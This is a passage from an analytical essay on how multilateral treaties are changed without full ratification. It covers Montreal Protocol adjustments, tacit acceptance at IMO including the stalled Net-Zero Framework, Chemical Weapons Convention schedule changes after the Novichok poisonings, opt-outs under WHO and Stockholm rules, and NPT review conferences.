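Four adjustments have well-documented dates. The London dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium. The others come from three United Nations depositary notices: *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the notice on the 1997 meeting, and *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

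| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Days between | Months, with six months' prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 | 14.2 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 | 14.0 |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 261 | 14.6 |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 | 13.4 |

The revision lag, counted from the formal proposal to the date the change binds, is about 14 months. Fixed waiting periods account for 12 of these, and most of the rest is the time the depositary takes to send out its notice, which was 60 days in 1995–96 and 42 days in 2018. The parties can shorten the second waiting period by setting another date in the decision itself. They have sometimes set a later date instead, as when they delayed the new figure for methyl bromide until 1 January 1997.

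Fourteen months is also close to the minimum under the standard timetable. The parties normally meet once a year, so a government that misses the six-month deadline may have to wait for the next meeting, which would bring the total to about 26 months. Expert assessment and private bargaining come before any formal proposal, and neither has a deadline. A new limit can enter into force long before it has much effect. The London schedule became law in March 1991, but its 50 percent limit on CFCs did not apply until 1995.

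Still, adjustments can take effect much faster than amendments that need ratification. Canada took almost thirteen years to bring the Antarctic amendment on animals and plants into force. The Quito adjustments took effect for Canada on 21 June 2019, the same day as for every other party (Canada Treaty Series, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2019).

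### New chemicals need a ratified amendment

Article 2(9) allows the parties to adjust limits only on "controlled substances", which are those listed in the treaty's annexes. A harmful chemical that is not listed has no limit to adjust, and adding it to the annexes takes an amendment and a new round of ratifications.

The parties used both procedures for methyl bromide. They added it to the treaty with the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. In 1995 they adjusted the treaty to set a phase-out date of 2010 for developed countries, and in 1997 they adjusted it again to bring that date forward to 2005. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added bromochloromethane, a chemical related to the halons. That amendment came into force in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

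Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the longest-running case. Manufacturers adopted them as coolants because they do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the protocol in 2009, and governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026). The amendment begins by redefining "controlled substance" (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019). It came into force on 1 January 2019, nearly ten years after the first proposal.

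Ratification caused only part of that delay. More than six of the ten years passed before there was an agreed text, and an adjustment would have needed much the same persuasion. Governments had also chosen in advance that the amendment would take effect on 1 January 2019, provided at least 20 parties ratified. Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago took the total past 20 on 17 November 2017, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*, more than thirteen months before that date.

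The need for ratification has had more effect on who is bound. An adjustment would have bound all 198 parties on the same day, but in July 2026, almost ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, only 173 had ratified it. The other 25, including Iran, had no obligation to limit HFCs. Tehran Times' *Iran urges stronger global efforts to safeguard ozone layer* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's ozone unit blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure.

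The London Amendment partly closes this gap. It treats a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical, even if the state belongs to the protocol. Other parties must then refuse to trade the chemical with it. But governments postponed this trade ban for HFCs. The Irish Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019) notes that the changes to the article on trade with non-parties did not come into force with the rest of the HFC amendment in 2019.

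Now that HFCs are listed, the parties can tighten their limits by adjustment. Civil society groups asked for faster cuts at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* (2026). Such an adjustment would have little effect in the 25 states outside the amendment, because they have accepted no HFC limit that the others could lower.

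### Seven adjusting meetings and no votes

According to UNEP's official list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, the parties have adopted adjustments at seven of their meetings. Several of these adjustments cover hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Phase-out of CFCs and halons by 2000 |
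| Copenhagen, 1992 | Faster schedules for chemicals already on the lists |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide phase-out by 2010; lower cap on HCFCs; developing countries to follow the London schedule ten years later |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out in developed countries by 2005; other schedules tightened |
| Beijing, 1999 | Further changes for several listed chemicals, including methyl bromide |
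| Montreal, 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | New wording on developed countries' last uses of HCFCs |

Adjustments can also relax a rule. In Quito the parties let developed countries use a small remaining HCFC allowance for a few more purposes, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment.

The published record shows no adjustment since 2018. In July 2025 delegates reviewed the small amount of HCFCs that developing countries may use to service old equipment after 2030, and left it unchanged. The parties took 20 decisions that November, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) mentions no adjustment among them. Press accounts of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali report a decision on funding but no adjustment.

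The parties have never held a vote. In July 2026 they held an extraordinary meeting to settle a dispute over who should represent the Eastern European states on the committee that examines non-compliance. Megumi Seki, the treaty's executive secretary, hoped that they could avoid a vote, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin says "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". They approved the committee's members by acclamation. So every adjustment to date has passed by consensus, and the parties have never used the two-thirds rule, including the group majorities that they negotiated in 1990.

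One explanation is that the possibility of a vote leads governments to compromise. A government that expects to lose may settle for a concession, such as a later date or an exemption, and then join the consensus. Another explanation is that the parties don't propose anything that an important member would resist to the end, in which case the voting rule adds little. Both explanations predict that nobody votes, so the record cannot distinguish between them. The Montreal Protocol is therefore not evidence that powerful states will obey a limit after losing a vote on it.

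A dispute over methyl bromide slightly favours the second explanation. In November 2003 the parties deadlocked over how much of the pesticide farmers could keep using after the 2005 deadline. They reached agreement at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. The dispute concerned exemptions, not an adjustment, but the parties kept negotiating instead of voting.

### Other explanations for the treaty's success

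Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). But the treaty had other advantages that might explain this success regardless of how it was revised.

Industry found replacements for CFCs at a cost that governments could accept, but substitutes for methyl bromide were scarcer. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes it as a widely used pesticide without comparable replacements. The United States had cut its use to less than 39 percent of the 1991 level. It still asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the first year of the ban, and the other parties granted 8,942 tonnes across sixteen uses.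 The parties adjusted the methyl bromide schedule under the same procedure as the CFC schedule, and the date formally bound every party, but it did not end the use of a chemical that farmers could not easily replace.

A small number of large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made the industry easier to regulate. Much nitrous oxide, by contrast, comes from fertilised soil on millions of farms. In July 2026 Lesotho described it as the last ozone-depleting substance that the protocol does not control and asked for a further expert assessment, but withdrew the request by the end of the week. The same parties, expert panels and fund are concerned with nitrous oxide, so its absence from the treaty suggests that these institutions are not enough when the sources are so dispersed.

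Developing countries also had less reason to resist faster schedules because they could expect help with the cost. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute and which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. Under the same amendment, a developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may say so, and the other parties may not start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have considered its case.

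The Fund may soon test how much this matters. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), compared with $965 million for the previous three years. Australia and the United States had argued that the previous sum far exceeded what developing countries needed. If the money was a large part of why developing countries accepted faster cuts in the 1990s, they will be less willing to accept faster HFC cuts now.

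The protocol's trade rules discourage states from staying out or leaving. Parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. These bans support Article 2(9) in particular, because a rule that binds all parties means little if a party can leave without much loss. The parties have also restricted trade with a member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first sanction of its kind under the treaty.

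Expert panels gave governments a common set of figures to debate. Their advice does not guarantee agreement. In 2003 governments deadlocked over methyl bromide even though two expert bodies had evaluated each country's request. The panels also cannot always explain what they measure. In 2025 they found a gap of 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes between the emissions of the gas HFC-23 that they inferred from atmospheric measurements and those they could account for from reports and estimates.

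These advantages were largely in place by 1990 and operated together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Comparing CFCs, methyl bromide and nitrous oxide suggests that the cost of giving up a chemical largely determines whether governments will agree to a limit, whatever the procedure. The fund and the trade rules helped to make agreement attractive and leaving expensive. The adjustment procedure's contribution is narrower but easier to see. Once governments agreed on a tighter limit, it bound every party within about eight months, whereas 25 parties are still outside the Kigali Amendment.

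### Bound without consent?

Article 2(9) seems to conflict with the principle that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. In 1988 the US Senate approved a treaty whose deepest scheduled cut in CFCs was 50 percent. An adjustment adopted in London two years later required the United States to end their use by 2000, and the Senate did not vote on it. American negotiators supported the change, but under the same rule a government can be bound by a decision it voted against.

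The usual reply is that each state consented to the procedure when it joined. The clause was in the treaty from the beginning, so states could see that the limits might tighten. It also covers only chemicals already on the lists, and a party that objects strongly can withdraw. On this view, the state is like a shareholder, who agrees to accept majority decisions by buying shares.

That answers the legal objection, but it is a weaker account of democratic approval. A legislature that accepts a procedure cannot know what later meetings will do with it, and the power does not expire. Much of the democratic justification therefore depends on the clause being narrow. The parties have asked legislatures to accept in advance new dates and percentages for known chemicals, and have gone back to them to add new chemicals and trade rules.

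American law recognizes adjustments in general but limits their effect for methyl bromide. When Congress wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto" as well as amendments that have entered into force. After the 1997 adjustment on methyl bromide, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to end production on the protocol's schedule, but no faster than the schedule "in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later brought the date forward again, the EPA could not have relied on that instruction to match the new date.

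The 2006 ruling concerned the same ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over the EPA's rule on exemptions for 2005. The parties had decided that a country should allow new production for critical uses only if existing stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their needs. The EPA allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting the full national stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the total exemption for that year. NRDC argued that this violated the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act.

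The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim on 29 August 2006. It held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", so federal courts cannot enforce them. If they were law, Judge Randolph wrote, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid that constitutional problem, he read the exemption clause as an agreement to agree later, a political commitment that governments would enforce through negotiation. He also noted that the parties had not used their non-compliance procedure against the United States. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was narrow.

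The court did not decide whether the parties can bind the United States by vote, though commentators sometimes treat the case as if it did. NRDC and the EPA both accepted that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted separately that the statutory definition of the protocol includes adjustments. The ruling also did not release the United States from any obligation under international law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questioned whether such decisions are really only political commitments and observed that other commentators had found the constitutional argument very appealing.

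That argument applies to adjustments too, in principle. An adjustment also changes American obligations without a new Senate vote, and the 1990 definition, read literally, brings it into the statute automatically. The government's best answer is that Congress accepted such changes in advance for a short list of chemicals, with expert assessments to guide the parties. That defense would be weaker for a clause that let a majority regulate new subjects. The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide the point, and because every adjustment has passed by consensus, none has been imposed on the United States over its formal objection.

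## Changes that bind unless a state objects

Tacit acceptance usually constrains a reluctant government less than the Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments do. The parties adopt a change and set a deadline for objections, and the change binds every party that has not objected by then. A government that does nothing therefore no longer delays the others. The effect of an objection depends on the treaty. It may exempt only the objecting state (an opt-out), or it may only send the proposal to a vote. Some treaties also drop the change if enough states object.

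### Safety rules for ships

The best-known version of the procedure grew out of a failure in shipping law. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for the construction, fire protection and lifesaving equipment of merchant ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers it. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances.

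IMO attributes the delay in the six amendments to the percentage rule, which usually required more acceptances for an amendment than the treaty had needed to come into force. The current convention, the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974), needed only 25 states with half the world's merchant tonnage to enter into force. By May 2016 it had 162 parties, so an amendment needing acceptance by two thirds of them would have required 108. Governments had adopted all six amendments themselves, so slow paperwork was probably a bigger obstacle than opposition. In 1974 they incorporated the stalled changes into the new convention, which came into force on 25 May 1980, about fourteen years after the first of the six was adopted.

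Under the 1974 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), amendments to the technical chapters no longer need the parties' express acceptance. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and IMO sends it to all the parties. It counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the Committee sets one, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months after acceptance. A state that objected is exempt until it withdraws its objection, and any other state can delay applying the amendment for up to a year by notifying IMO before it enters into force. Changes to the convention's articles and opening chapter still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

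IMO says that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, but the interval is partly a choice. The UK Government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) shows that one amendment from May 2014 took effect on 1 January 2016, about 19 months later, while another from May 2016 took effect on 1 January 2020, more than 43 months later. IMO tries to bring most SOLAS changes into force together every four years, so that shipyards do not face new rules every few months.

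By 2021 governments had amended SOLAS 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times, according to an IMO list cited by Bélanger and Morin. The default rule was one reason. Another is that, unless an amendment states otherwise, changes to a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, so owners do not have to rebuild existing ships. An objection also does little for a state's shipowners if foreign ports require the new standard anyway.

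Most opt-out clauses cover matters of detail. Of the 74 procedures in Bélanger and Morin's survey that bind every party except those that object, 69 apply only to annexes. Some lawyers still worry that governments with few diplomats will be bound by rules they never really considered. A ministry with two people working on shipping could easily miss the deadline to object.

### The Net-Zero Framework

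In 2025 governments tried to use tacit acceptance for a much larger change than lifeboat rules, the Net-Zero Framework. This draft set of amendments to MARPOL, IMO's convention on pollution from ships, would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charge them for emissions above a limit. The money would go to low-emission ships and to countries vulnerable to climate change. The framework would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025). The committee approved the draft that April with 63 states in favour and the United States absent.

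The committee planned to adopt the framework at a special session in October 2025. MARPOL gives its parties at least ten months to object to a change of this kind. The change takes effect six months after that period ends unless a third of the parties, or states with half the world's tonnage, object. A ship's tonnage counts toward the state whose flag it flies, whoever owns the ship, so a few states with large registries have much of this blocking power. One of them, Liberia, opposed adoption.

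Before the session, the United States threatened other governments with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* also reports US threats of sanctions and visa restrictions on countries that backed a global fee. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large fleets, threatened to break with the rest of the European Union.

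On the second day of the session, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. Two thirds of the parties would then have had to notify IMO in writing that they accepted the framework before it could take effect. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that Saudi Arabia supported the request, and that both governments thought the slower procedure was appropriate because states were so divided on the measure. The United States accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states led the defence of the existing rule, and Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China had voted for the framework the day before but seemed to favour the American request.

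The request for explicit acceptance, though apparently procedural, could have prevented the framework from ever taking effect. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the draft contains fixed dates, with the first monitoring year beginning on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, some of those dates could have passed before the framework came into force, if it ever did. The committee's chair said that most states wanted to keep tacit acceptance, but the committee never voted on the question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and on 17 October the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. The motion needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two thirds of the MARPOL parties voting, so adjournment was an easier target for opponents.

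The United States put so much effort into stopping the other MARPOL parties from adopting the amendment because its own objection would have relieved the government of its duties without sparing American shipowners the cost. Any party can decline an amendment and become a non-party for the purposes of that amendment, but the other parties must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own. An American ship calling at Rotterdam could therefore have faced the charge even if the United States had notified IMO of its objection.

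In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework, National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. A submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission* called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". The draft survived the committee's spring session unchanged. Observers of the September talks thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system of pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But five more days of talks in November did not settle the differences.

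The committee was due to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), it instead extended its ordinary meeting to that date and did not vote on adoption. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* gives October 2027 as the new date for the vote and reports that governments may consider a weaker alternative, with a more gradual start and less revenue. They would have to approve that text in April 2027 before adopting it. Since either version would take effect sixteen months after adoption, neither could bind any state before about February 2029.

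Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratification, but governments still have to adopt the change. It can make adoption harder when the stakes are high, because states that might have voted for a text and then not ratified it know that silence will bind them. BIMCO was somewhat reassured that the committee never decided to switch from tacit acceptance, because ordinary amendments to MARPOL and SOLAS depend on it.

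### Novichok agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, objecting to a change does not exempt a state from it. The convention forbids states to make, keep or use any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. An annex sorts certain chemicals into three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin.

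An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a conference at which a majority of all the parties vote in favour and none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Article XV provides a faster procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes. All changes to the schedules follow this procedure. It cannot be used to change some parts of the annexes, including the rules on challenge inspections (surprise visits that one party can demand on another's territory).

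The fast track starts when a party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. If the Council recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval. The whole process should take about a year.

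If even one party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if there is no consensus. The conference can also decide whether the proposal counts as technical. A single party can therefore delay a change but not block it, and an approved change binds the parties that objected to it.

Governments tested this after attackers poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a group that Soviet chemists had developed and that the schedules did not list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

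| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia makes a proposal of its own, covering five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the three-country proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia objects within the 90 days, which sends the proposal to the conference |
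| October 2019 | The Council recommends a revised, shorter Russian proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes enter into force for all parties |

The three-country proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. Without Russia's objection, it would have taken effect around October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. Russia also gained from objecting, because the final package included chemicals it had proposed. The threat of a two-thirds vote may have encouraged the compromise, but, as with the Montreal Protocol, there is no proof of this because the decision was made by consensus. The chemicals in the package were the first added to the schedules since the convention came into force in 1997.

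Within weeks of the change, in August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW later found that his samples contained a Novichok nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not among them. The ban still covered it, because the convention prohibits poisons according to their purpose, whether or not they are listed. That general rule matters more than the speed of the fast track, which only keeps declarations and inspections up to date.

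### Rejecting the 2024 health amendments

The International Health Regulations use a true opt-out. They require states to detect and report outbreaks that may cross borders, and they limit needless restrictions on travel and trade. Under Article 22 of the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), regulations adopted by its assembly bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within a set period. This was bold for 1946, when governments expected to ratify almost all new international obligations.

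In June 2024 the assembly adopted amendments by consensus. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one, and added provisions on access to medical products and on financing for poorer countries. WHO notified its members on 19 September 2024. Members then had ten months to object, and the amendments took effect a year after the notice, less than sixteen months after their adoption.

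The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected to vague wording that they thought might let WHO influence American health policy and encourage censorship. The government had already given notice in January that it would leave WHO, but it said that the amendments would bind it despite the withdrawal unless it objected. The right to refuse individual amendments could hardly have kept the United States in the organisation, because the American complaints were about WHO's handling of Covid-19, WHO's independence and the size of American contributions.

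States can opt out of changes to the opt-out deadline itself. The ten-month limit dates from a 2022 amendment, which shortened it from eighteen months. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that amendment, so they kept the eighteen-month limit and had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments.

### Split obligations

Repeated opt-outs can leave a treaty with many versions in force at once. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, such as the pesticide DDT. It began with twelve chemicals, and its parties have added others since 2009. Bélanger and Morin counted 20 additions, of which China had accepted 11, India 8 and Australia none.

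These numbers are low because states can choose the default. Under the Stockholm Convention's tacit acceptance procedure, an addition binds most parties a year after notification unless they object. But Article 25 allows a state to declare when it joins that no addition will bind it until it ratifies that addition. Australia, China and India made that declaration. If they do nothing, an addition does not bind them, and they face the same backlog of paperwork that held up the early SOLAS amendments.

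The counts have changed since Bélanger and Morin compiled them. In December 2022, China's legislature approved amendments covering five more chemicals or groups of chemicals, including short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are used in metalworking fluids and plastics. The list also had three additions in 2023 and three in 2025. Some governments restrict listed chemicals under domestic law without having formally accepted the amendments. Australia, for example, has restricted the manufacture, import and use of PFOS, PFOA and PFHxS since July 2025. Such a state may have little objection to the substance of an amendment, but the other parties cannot hold it to a domestic law that it is free to repeal.

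Bélanger and Morin suggest measuring the damage from opt-outs by counting pairs of states, since a treaty can be seen as a set of promises between each pair of parties. Six parties form 15 pairs. If one opts out of an amendment, the old text still governs its relations with the other five, or a third of the pairs. If two opt out, the old text governs nine pairs (four for each with the remaining states, plus the pair they form together), although two thirds of the parties have accepted the amendment.

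A treaty with n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parties. If k parties opt out of a change, the new text applies to (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2 pairs and the old text applies to the rest. The ten herring states form 45 pairs. When seven accept the lower catch limit and three refuse, the new limit applies to 21 pairs and the old one to 24, so a 70 percent majority changes the limit for fewer than half the pairs. A single opt-out keeps the old text in force for 2/n of the pairs, which is a third among six states but only about 1 percent among 180.

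Counting the pairs of states that have accepted a change makes opt-outs look harmless in large treaties, which can be misleading. The count gives every pair equal weight, but a single large producer may account for most of a chemical's output. It also suits reciprocal promises, such as tariff cuts, better than rules that each state owes to all the others. How well a ban on producing a pesticide protects Arctic wildlife depends on how many tonnes countries stop making, not on how many pairs of them have accepted it. Similarly, the effect on the herring depends on the share of the catch that the three refusing states land.

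### When an opt-out keeps a state in

A state with an opt-out will stay as long as the old terms are worth more to it than leaving. The opt-out probably helped keep China in the Stockholm Convention, where it refused some additions and later accepted several of them. China would have been harder to bring back if it had left, although nobody can show that it would have left without the opt-out.

This procedure works best when one state's refusal does little harm to the others. Other governments can still ban a pesticide to protect their own farm workers if India does not. The procedure works badly for a shared resource such as herring, where one large fleet's refusal can lead others to refuse too. The state that opted out remains a party, attends the meetings and sees the catch data, but is not bound by the part of the treaty that mattered. The opt-out is then a legal form of partial withdrawal,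 and it is easier than leaving because it takes only a letter and the state keeps its other benefits.

In many cases, the value of keeping an objecting state in a treaty depends on whether the old terms are still useful. If the parties are tightening a limit that already helps, a state that stays under the old limit still contributes. If they are amending the treaty because a new technology has made the old limit pointless, a state that keeps the old terms contributes nothing, and its formal membership hides this. Withdrawal would at least make the situation clear to the other parties.

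Opting out also does little for a state whose companies would still face the rule abroad, as they would have under the Net-Zero Framework, or whose grievance is with the organisation itself, as the United States' was when it left WHO. Japan left the whaling convention even though that treaty allows members to object to individual decisions.

An opt-out also does not help a state that wants looser terms than those it first accepted, because it only lets the state refuse additions. Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban convention because of an obligation they had accepted when they joined, so a right to reject later amendments would not have helped them.

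## Review conferences and reinterpretation: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Parties that cannot change a treaty's text can still meet to assess how it is working and agree on what its words mean. Any one of more than thirty governments can block an amendment to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its parties have held eleven such meetings since 1975. The treaty required only the first, and Article VIII lets a majority of the parties call further meetings at five-year intervals, according to the text on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

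### What a review conference can do

A review conference compares what states have done with what the treaty requires, usually article by article, and recommends next steps. If the ten herring states held one, they could record that two fleets have exceeded their limits, promise to scrap some old trawlers, and agree to count discarded fish as "catch". They could not lower the 50,000-tonne limit without an amendment. The promise about trawlers is a political commitment, so breaking it would embarrass a state but would not breach the treaty. The agreement about discarded fish has more legal weight because it can determine how a court interprets the limit.

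The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) sets out when a shared reading of a treaty counts as a "subsequent agreement" under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The parties must share an understanding of what the treaty means, know that they share it, and accept it. The form hardly matters, so a conference resolution will do, and the agreement need not be legally binding in itself. The final text of the conclusions is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019).

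Consensus is not enough to show that the parties agree on an interpretation, because it means only that nobody formally objected. A state can join a consensus while stating that it rejects part of the text. In 2002 the president of a biodiversity conference declared a decision adopted over Australia's formal objection, and such a decision cannot be evidence that all the parties agree. The text must also concern the treaty's meaning, and the Commission observes that parties often intend no legal effect. If states go on acting as though they had never accepted an interpretation, they probably did not accept it.

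A subsequent agreement has limited force even when it meets these conditions. A court must weigh it together with the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose, and may still reach a different result. The General Assembly's text also presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it.

Within those limits, interpretation can do a lot. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it does not specify whom or what they must harm. In 1991 its review conference stated that the ban covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as people.

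The parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste used the same method to bring a stalled amendment into force. Governments had adopted it in 1995 to stop exports of such waste from richer to poorer countries. It needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties, but the text did not make clear whether that meant the parties at the time of adoption or the current parties, whose number kept growing. In 2011 the parties agreed by consensus to use the smaller number at the time of adoption. Japan accepted this reading "only in this particular instance". The amendment came into force in 2019 with far fewer ratifications than the other count would have required.

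Most review conferences may vote on matters of substance after exhausting every effort at consensus, and the NPT's rules allow a two-thirds majority to decide. The treaty's parties have never adopted a final document that way. A vote would identify the states that reject the document, so the document could not establish a reading that all the parties share.

### The extension of 1995

The NPT once gave a majority of its parties power over all of them. Article X provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties could decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. No legislature had to ratify the decision.

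The parties extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), a short guide, records that they did so without a vote. More than a hundred governments had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension and could have won a vote, but supporters also wanted the sceptics' agreement and made concessions to get it. The parties adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles that included a 1996 deadline for completing a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Kimball (2021), in *Toward a Successful NPT Review*, credits these disarmament commitments with making the extension possible.

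Arab governments received a separate resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia. It called on every state in the region to join the NPT, on Israel to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and on governments to work towards a zone without weapons of mass destruction. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who helped to draft the stronger review process, calls the resolution an essential part of the package that persuaded the Arab states (Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*). He writes that, thirty-one years later, none of its requirements has been met.

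The 1995 extension is better evidence for the influence of an unused vote than anything in the Montreal Protocol's record, because there was demonstrably a majority in favour. The extension also weakened the states that had bargained so well, because renewal for fixed periods would have given them further chances to refuse. After 1995 the states without nuclear weapons had a permanent obligation, while the promises they received in exchange depended on later conferences.

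### Thirteen steps, 64 actions and three failures

The conference of 2000 agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. These included bringing the test ban treaty into force, finishing negotiations within five years on a ban on producing material for bombs, and preserving the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. The test ban treaty has not come into force, and the ban on producing bomb material has not been agreed. The 2005 conference spent much of its time in a dispute over its agenda.

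Rauf regards the undertaking of 2000 as a legal commitment. That is arguable, since the undertaking can be read as an agreed interpretation of Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It is much harder to argue that the other steps agreed that year are binding, because they list actions and do not interpret any article. The nuclear-weapon states have hardly behaved since then as if they thought they had accepted a binding interpretation.

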